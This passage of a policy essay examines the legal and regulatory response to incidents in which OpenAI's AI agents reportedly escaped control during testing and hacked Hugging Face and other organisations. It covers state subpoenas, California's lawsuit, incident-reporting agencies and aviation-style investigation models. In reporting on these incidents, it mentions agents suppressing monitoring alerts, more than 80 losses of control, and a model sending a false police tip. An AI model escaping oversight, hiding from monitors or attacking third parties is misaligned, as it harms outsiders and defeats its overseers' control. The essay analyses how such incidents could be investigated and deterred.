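| Reported 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 states | A letter telling it to preserve records | No, but destroying them could amount to obstruction |
| 21 August | Alabama's attorney general | A subpoena | Yes |
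| 9 September | Senator Hawley | A request for documents by 1 October | No, unless a committee subpoena followed |
| Reported 30 September | Federal Trade Commission | An inquiry into several developers | Yes, to any formal demand |
| About 30 September | California's attorney general | An investigative subpoena | Yes |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | A lawsuit | Yes |

The Republican attorneys general first sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve records, because records can be lost. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported the letter 13 days after OpenAI's first public statement. Once a company receives a preservation letter, it can't claim it didn't know the records mattered, so it has to stop routine deletion that day. The letter doesn't require the company to hand anything over.

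The coalition also called on OpenAI to halt all the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed it could run them responsibly, according to Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The states had no court order to enforce this demand. Some of their early statements were also imprecise. Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. The company had been testing the model, and the difference matters under any law that applies only to products on the market.

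Alabama was the first of these states known to use compulsory process. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI's general counsel a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law and wants all potentially relevant documents. A state attorney general can issue such a demand without evidence of a hacking crime if they suspect that a company misled consumers, for instance about how safely it tests its models.

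The FTC's inquiry creates the same danger that Joseph Sullivan faced at Uber. He obstructed an agency that was already investigating the company, and the statute he violated also protects inquiries by congressional committees. With the FTC and a Senate subcommittee both asking questions, a misleading answer about an old incident can be a federal crime even if the incident itself was not.

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* places California's subpoena a day after the reports about the FTC. The date of service is slightly uncertain. The notice from the California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), went online late on 30 September and says the office served the subpoena "yesterday", while some news reports put the service in October. Tom's Hardware's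 *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

### What California alleges

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Florida's attorney general had earlier asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, so either that case was about something else or Reuters overlooked it.

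The complaint brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and neither depends on the CFAA's test of intent. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that a statement was likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone meant it to. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. The state has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

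What OpenAI could have foreseen becomes central here. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and assured the public that such tests ran under strict control. If a court agrees, OpenAI's published safety promises will have helped make it liable.

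The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and at least one seems to conflict with the published record. The complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own responders found the link on 20 July and told Hugging Face. The state may have meant Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July, which prompted OpenAI to contact Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers will no doubt raise the point, but in either version the company was unaware of the attack for about a week after it began.

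According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that there had been more than 80 losses of control. Bonta's press statement called the Hugging Face incident "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound comparable. Some may have involved only an agent reading a file it should not have read. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, which is part of the state's complaint.

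California accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state says its subpoenas had produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that the state is inviting anyone with relevant information to come forward, which prosecutors tend to do when they have few documents.

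The accusation is serious but hard to judge from outside. About 47 days passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, and large companies often spend longer negotiating over what a broad subpoena covers. A state that thinks a company is withholding documents can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which is a smaller step than suing. But OpenAI had held the Hugging Face records since July and had already prepared many of them for METR, so it could have supplied a good part of them quickly. The complaint doesn't charge anyone with criminal obstruction.

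OpenAI's reply is mostly about its conduct since July. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He listed the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new reporting framework. None of that answers the charge that OpenAI withheld details of dozens of incidents, though companies seldom argue such a point through a spokesperson.

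The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be only $400,000. But California courts counted individual communications as violations in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of surgical mesh, and the penalties came to about $302 million. The bigger threats to OpenAI are probably the demand that it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and the request for an order controlling how it tests its models.

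No court has ruled on any of this. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated the same accusations in his 22 November newsletter. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### What a company cannot refuse, and what it can earn

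A US company can't refuse a subpoena on the ground that the answer would incriminate it. The Supreme Court held in 1906 that the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination doesn't protect corporations. In Braswell v. United States (1988), it ruled that an employee who holds a company's records has to produce them even if they incriminate the employee personally. So OpenAI can contest the breadth of a subpoena, withhold communications with its lawyers and ask for trade secrets to stay confidential, but it can't withhold a transcript just because it's damaging.

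Unlike the company, its engineers can each refuse to testify about their own conduct. Investigators may therefore have every log but no testimony from the people who could explain them, which is another reason to write down at the time why staff let a test continue.

Under the Justice Department's corporate enforcement policy, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and remedies the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances such as especially serious harm. The company still has to give up its gains and compensate victims. A company that discloses in good faith but misses a condition may still get a non-prosecution agreement and a fine up to 75% lower. The department revises these terms often, so lawyers need to check the current text before a client relies on it.

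To earn full credit, a company has to disclose misconduct to the Justice Department reasonably soon after learning of it, and before the government knows of it or is about to find out. A report to California's emergency office or a call to the affected organisation is not enough. OpenAI would have been an awkward case because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, so the government probably knew of the crime, if it was one, but not that OpenAI was the source. OpenAI might have earned full credit by calling the department promptly on 20 July, but it would have had a much weaker claim if it had called after the public statement of 21 July.

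For a developer whose model acted on its own, the offer may also be worth less than it looks. An offer not to prosecute has little value if prosecutors could not have brought a case, and most of the lawyers above doubt that they could bring this one. The policy is more useful while the cause remains uncertain, because an employee may turn out to have directed the agent. It binds only federal prosecutors, so OpenAI could have done everything the department asks and still received Alabama's subpoena and California's lawsuit.

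### Does liability make developers less candid?

At the hearing of 30 September, METR president Chris Painter urged companies and the government to share more about incidents so that others could learn from them. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the harm their products cause. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) presents the larger conflict as one between hard liability rules and voluntary commitments, but information sharing and liability may also conflict. A company that expects to pay for an incident has a reason to disclose little or nothing about it.

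California's case gives that worry some support. KPBS reports that the state built much of its complaint from OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October, OpenAI revealed that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. About a month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Safety researchers would want any developer to publish such findings, but the lawsuit uses both as evidence against OpenAI. A lawyer at a rival developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should not have published them.

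Legal pressure did not stop OpenAI from publishing. By 21 August the company had received the letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena. It published its technical report five days later, its reporting framework in September, and the two damaging findings after California's subpoena. The pressure may have made these documents more guarded, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have written without it.

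Voluntary disclosure wasn't working well even before lawyers became involved. Reuters observes that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI's staff had seen the activity on the German wiki and published nothing, which fear of California's complaint can't explain because the complaint didn't exist yet.

The strongest evidence for liability is the gap between the 80 or more losses of control and the smaller number OpenAI had made public. The gap emerged after an official with subpoena power asked questions. The two figures may not count the same things, so it would be wrong to assume the company hid the difference. But without the state's questions, the public might not know about the gap.

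Liability hasn't produced detailed disclosure. Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that Bonta complained OpenAI gave too little information about dozens of other incidents. The fullest account of how any of these intrusions worked still comes from OpenAI's voluntary report and from METR, which OpenAI agreed to let in. Bonta had a subpoena and got only the total number of incidents, while METR got the reasoning of 1,300 agents. This is roughly what one would expect, since a company facing a lawsuit discloses only what it has to.

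The risk of liability can also lead companies to keep better records. Mondaq advises companies to document every decision to weaken a safeguard before they make it, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because this record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. Such a record of the 27 June decision would be useful to investigators. The advice conflicts with the common practice of telling forensic firms to write as little as possible after a data breach. Which practice companies follow may depend on whether courts reward those that kept records.

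The threat of liability seems to have brought out more information than it suppressed, although one company over five months is thin evidence. It does make companies less candid, mostly in their explanations, which other developers need to prevent the next intrusion. California could reduce this effect by basing its penalties on what OpenAI did and failed to report, and by giving the company credit for the research it published. OpenAI could publish the full count with a definition of "loss of control" and a line or two on each case. This would do the company little harm now that the number is public, and it would let outsiders see how many of the 80 cases resembled the Hugging Face case.

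## How the receiving agencies divide the work

One intrusion can lead to reports to the FBI, a cybersecurity agency, an AI testing centre, a state emergency office and a White House task force. None of them has both the power and the skills to find out why a model attacked a third party. The FBI can compel evidence, but its job is to find an offender, and the federal AI centre can test a model only if the developer agrees.

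The federal government divided this work before AI agents existed. In 2016, Presidential Policy Directive 41 assigned the FBI to pursue the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security to help the victim, and the Director of National Intelligence to support them. It did not assign any agency to study the attacker's engineering, presumably because no one expected the attacker to be a company that would cooperate.

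| Body | Can it demand evidence from a developer? | Can it examine a model? | Who else may learn of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Yes, with a warrant or a prosecutor's subpoena | Yes, but it would probably need outside experts | Prosecutors, and later any defendant |
| CISA | Not yet | Not its usual work | Other agencies, including law enforcement |
| Federal AI testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | No | Yes, by agreement | The White House, informally |
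| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | No | State attorney general, other state bodies, federal government |
| Super Intelligence Force | No power of its own | Only through other agencies | The agencies its members run |

### What each US body can do

The FBI has the strongest powers, but using them can keep evidence from people who need it. When prosecutors collect records through a grand jury, secrecy rules largely limit them to sharing the material for criminal enforcement, so engineers at another agency might never see it. If investigators decide that no person directed the model, they may close the case without anyone examining how its training contributed to the incident.

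CISA is better at spreading warnings than at investigating developers. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to it, and it has little power even over them. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 75% of these agencies missed a CISA deadline for securing cloud services. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that CISA could not compel them to comply. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

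A company that reports voluntarily can ask for protection under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* says the programme protects submitted information from disclosure. The law behind the programme also limits the use of this information in civil suits, but lets officials disclose it to investigate or prosecute a crime.

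When CIRCIA takes effect, CISA will be able to subpoena covered companies that fail to report. It may share what it obtains this way with prosecutors and regulators. Regulators may not base enforcement solely on a report that a company files properly, so a company that reports promptly is better protected than one that has to be subpoenaed.

A developer may also report a software flaw to Gold Eagle, which *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes as a Treasury-managed clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that advanced AI models find. A developer that reports only the flaw helps defenders fix it but doesn't tell them that an agent has already used it against someone.

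The testing centre in the Commerce Department, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has the most relevant expertise. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* names CAISSI and the National Security Agency (NSA) as the bodies that test models before release under a June executive order. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, welcoming a cut in the testing period from 90 days to 30 because developers could then take part without delaying releases. The voluntary scheme tests what a model might do. Reconstructing what hundreds of agents did requires logs and staff interviews, not just access to the model.

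CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Paul Christiano, who was the centre's head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee that governs OpenAI's safety practices, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He would therefore have to stay out of any examination of an OpenAI incident, even though few people know as much about AI safety.

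Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of the reports it receives, with the companies' identities removed. The act also lets the office designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, even if that standard does not require reports to be sent to California. A new federal system could therefore receive the reports that now go to the state.

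The Super Intelligence Force is building such a system. President Trump announced the task force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton has been a federal prosecutor and chaired the SEC but has no background in technology, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists reviewing how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks and jailbreaks among the group's tasks.

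*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. They assigned Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, to design the reporting system.

Clayton has since gone further, saying of agents that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The group is also considering mandatory reporting, the article says. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that companies promised at a meeting in early December to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet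 by 31 January to assess compliance with September's voluntary accord. None of this yet gives investigators a right to a developer's logs.

### Where a report stalls, and where it travels

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that their main distinction is between control incidents and cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not they harm outsiders. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data.

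This describes a model's own conduct much better than most older laws do. But the July intrusion was both kinds of incident, so a developer might send the engineering details to NIST and the flaw to CISA, leaving neither with the full account. Classification also depends on the cause, because the agencies exclude cases caused primarily by an adversary's instructions, such as text planted for the agent to read. A developer may not know about those instructions for days, so it would do better to send all three agencies the same account and mark the cause as undetermined.

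A report can also reach an enforcement agency faster than the sender expects. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the FTC, which is already investigating several developers. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to work with Clayton. Its targets include foreign states, criminal groups and companies that commit fraud. Nobody has announced a rule that would stop these bodies from sharing incident reports.

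Sometimes the affected organisation is itself the investigator, so notifying it also notifies law enforcement. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October.

Developers shouldn't count on the legal relief that the White House discussed on 12 November, because accounts differ on who would receive it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* refers to operators of critical infrastructure. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg in Arabic, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes a statement about "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections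 in place", which seems to mean victims. Even in Bloomberg's account, the relief was a recommendation to federal agencies and could not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from taking legal action.

### How air-crash investigators give way to the FBI

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents to establish their probable cause. It can issue subpoenas and examine wreckage, records and equipment. Manufacturers and airlines provide engineers to assist it, but it doesn't let lawyers or insurers represent them in the investigation, and it writes its conclusions alone. OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated the questions that METR and Redwood could examine.

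The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, and can blame the FAA for accidents. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the board found that systemic FAA failures had led to the collision near Washington a year earlier that killed 67 people. But the board can only recommend changes. *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to that investigation unacceptable. The board's independence is also limited, since President Trump removed a board member in 2025.

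Federal law bars the use of any part of the board's report in a civil suit for damages. The board's regulations allow the use of its factual reports, so a victim's family can use the measurements and records but needs its own experts to prove the cause. The bar doesn't cover criminal trials and, on its wording, doesn't cover a state's claim for civil penalties either. An AI law that copied it exactly would therefore probably not have kept an investigator's report out of California's case against OpenAI.

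The board normally has priority over other federal investigators. If a law enforcement agency suspects an intentional crime, the board must help preserve the evidence. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" an intentional criminal act, the board must yield priority to the FBI but may continue its own investigation.

Congress added this switch in 2000, after the two agencies had clashed over the explosion of TWA Flight 800. The FBI spent 16 months looking for evidence of a bomb or missile, and the board eventually blamed a fuel tank. Prosecutors can bring charges over an unintended crash without the switch. After a ValuJet crash in 1996, for example, they charged a maintenance company over its handling of hazardous cargo and the related paperwork.

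A model's own conduct doesn't fit either side of the agencies' division of work. It can look just like a deliberate attack, but a model can't commit a crime, and there may be no person who intended one.

Having safety investigators start makes sense in aviation because most plane crashes are accidents, but that default would also work differently for AI intrusions. Most break-ins are crimes, so nearly every intrusion would "reasonably indicate" a criminal act on its first day. A law that copied the aviation rule would send almost all of them to the FBI before anyone had read the prompts, and the rule has no formal step for returning priority to the safety investigators later.

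An AI version could use a different trigger for giving the FBI priority. Safety and criminal investigators would begin together and preserve evidence to the standard a court requires. The FBI would take priority if there was specific evidence that a person had directed the agent or knowingly let it continue, and would give priority back if that evidence was discredited. Investigators might still disagree about how long an engineer could wait before stopping an agent, but they would be judging a person's conduct instead of a model's state of mind.

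### NASA's promise to people who report

In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a ridge near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach, but the warning had circulated only within United. The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

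Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will also waive the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person's first in five years.

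The promise does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, without removing the names. An AI engineer would have trouble knowing whether the promise covered a report. An engineer who reported OpenAI's alarm of 27 June would have been describing a near miss, but after 11 July the same engineer would have been describing what looked like a federal crime. An AI scheme would have to base its protection on what the reporter knew when reporting, or it would deter people from reporting when the cause is uncertain.

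NASA's scheme also protects individuals from the FAA but not from their employers. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. A similar scheme for them would need to protect against both.

### Australia's limited-use rule

Australia limits how officials may use information that companies share about an incident, though the protection is narrower than the phrase "safe harbour" suggests. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, a company affected by a significant incident may voluntarily give information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response. Officials may use it for purposes such as helping the company, reducing the harm and briefing ministers, but not to investigate that company for a civil breach or take enforcement action over one. A companion law sets a similar limit for the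 Australian Signals Directorate.

Officials may use the information a company gives them to investigate a crime, but a court generally can't admit it as evidence against that company. There are exceptions, including prosecutions for giving false information. Regulators also keep their own powers, so they can still demand a server log from the company.

OpenAI would have had trouble relying on this rule after the Medicare intrusion. Parliament wrote it for the organisation affected by an incident, but OpenAI ran the system the intrusion came from. OpenAI also emailed Services Australia instead of the coordinator, so the rule probably didn't protect the information it sent. If Australia's planned AI legislation creates a duty to report, it could extend the rule to a developer that reports its own model, provided the developer has already told the affected organisation.

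### What the Cyber Safety Review Board showed

In 2022 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which resembled a small National Transportation Safety Board for hacking. Its members came from government and the security industry. In January 2025 the department dismissed all of them, along with the members of its other advisory committees, before the board had finished reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against telephone companies.

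The board's best-known report, from spring 2024, covered a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The board called the intrusion preventable and said Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

The investigation also led Microsoft to correct its account. In September 2023 the company published its theory that the hackers got the key from a file its software saved after a crash. It later realised that it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but left the theory online for months. Microsoft added a correction in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. A company that investigates itself may have little reason to reopen an explanation the public has accepted.

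The board had managed this without subpoena power because Microsoft cooperated. A company with more to fear might have refused. The board's other weaknesses were that some members had to recuse themselves because they worked for Microsoft's competitors, and that the department could abruptly end its work. Australia's 2024 act created a comparable Cyber Incident Review Board that reviews incidents without assigning blame. It can require organisations to produce documents if they decline a request, but a minister approves its terms of reference.

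### Proposals for investigating AI incidents

Many proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus on collecting reports, and fewer address who should investigate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events, which existing regulators could use to find risks within their powers. The report's principle for this system refers to harm after a model's release. A system limited to such harm would have missed the unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

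In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan ask developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and to make them available to investigators. They separate causes in the system, such as its training, from causes in its surroundings, such as planted instructions, and from errors in how the agent understood its task. Their framework would help any investigator.

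In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that also covers freely downloadable models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The company that trained such a model usually has no logs of what it did, so an investigator would have to rely on affected organisations and whoever ran the agent. According to Hoefer, the research organisation GovAI recommends collecting reports of near misses and encouraging early, candid reporting. METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour back to training.

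| Proposal | Independence | Access to evidence | Confidentiality | Route to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Depends on the agency chosen | Reports of harm after release | Left to the system's design | Regulators could act on reports |
| Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan | Depends on the investigator | Strong, if developers comply | Records may be sensitive; no new legal shield | Not settled |
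| Matias and Zhang | Central to the proposal | Harder for downloadable models | Would need rules | Would need rules |
| METR | Outside investigators | Training records, if the company agrees or a law requires it | By contract, without a law | Ordinary subpoenas still apply |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Developer investigates itself | Developer keeps full records | Voluntary sharing | No special barrier announced |
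| Michael's reporting system | Inside the administration | Still in design | Still in design | FTC's chair helps lead the task force |

None of these passes all four tests. The two federal efforts have the best chance of receiving reports soon, but they are weak on independence, and a developer can't tell in advance where its report will go. METR's proposal is stronger on independence and depth, but without legislation it depends on the consent of the company under investigation. They all lack an investigator with a legal right to access logs, models and staff, and with no role in prosecuting or promoting the industry.

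### Does protection shield negligent companies?

Critics of these schemes reasonably object that a developer could ignore alarms for six weeks, let its agents break into a hospital and harm patients, and then file a frank report that nobody may use against it. Companies might also send embarrassing documents to the investigator just to keep anyone else from obtaining them.

Lawmakers can meet much of this objection by protecting the report without protecting the underlying facts. For cyber incidents, CIRCIA keeps a company's report, and documents prepared solely to produce it, out of evidence, but leaves every other record open to subpoena. If the same rule applied to the July case, OpenAI's explanation to investigators of why its staff let the test continue on 27 June would be inadmissible, but the alarm, the staff messages from that day and the agents' transcripts could still be used as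 evidence.

The separation isn't perfect, because a prosecutor who has read the report knows which messages to ask for, even if the report never appears in court. Legislators could bar safety investigators from passing it to prosecutors, but then a report that revealed a deliberate attack might never reach them. It seems better to let investigators refer evidence of intentional crime, deliberate concealment or a continuing danger to life, and to make prosecutors obtain everything else independently.

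Protection should also come with conditions. NASA's ten-day limit rewards people who report before they are caught, and an AI law could set a shorter limit. The law could also withdraw protection from a company that destroys logs, gives a false account or fails to warn the affected organisation. A negligent company that met every condition would still face a lawsuit based on its own records, and the plaintiffs would at least know that those records existed.
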